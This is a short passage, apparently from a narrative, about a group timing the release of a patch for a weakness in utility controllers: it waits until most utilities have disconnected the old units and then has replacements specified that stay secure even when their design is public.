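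The update is ready on day 70, but the group holds it back for another month because releasing it would partly reveal the weakness to anyone who compares the new software with the old. By day 95, 188 of the 200 utilities with old controllers have confirmed that they are disconnected. Waiting for the last 12 would leave the other 400 without the update while the risk of a leak grows. State inspectors visit the 12 that week, and the group publishes on time.

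When the city orders replacements, the contract requires controllers that stay safe even if their design becomes public, with keys the utility can change itself.
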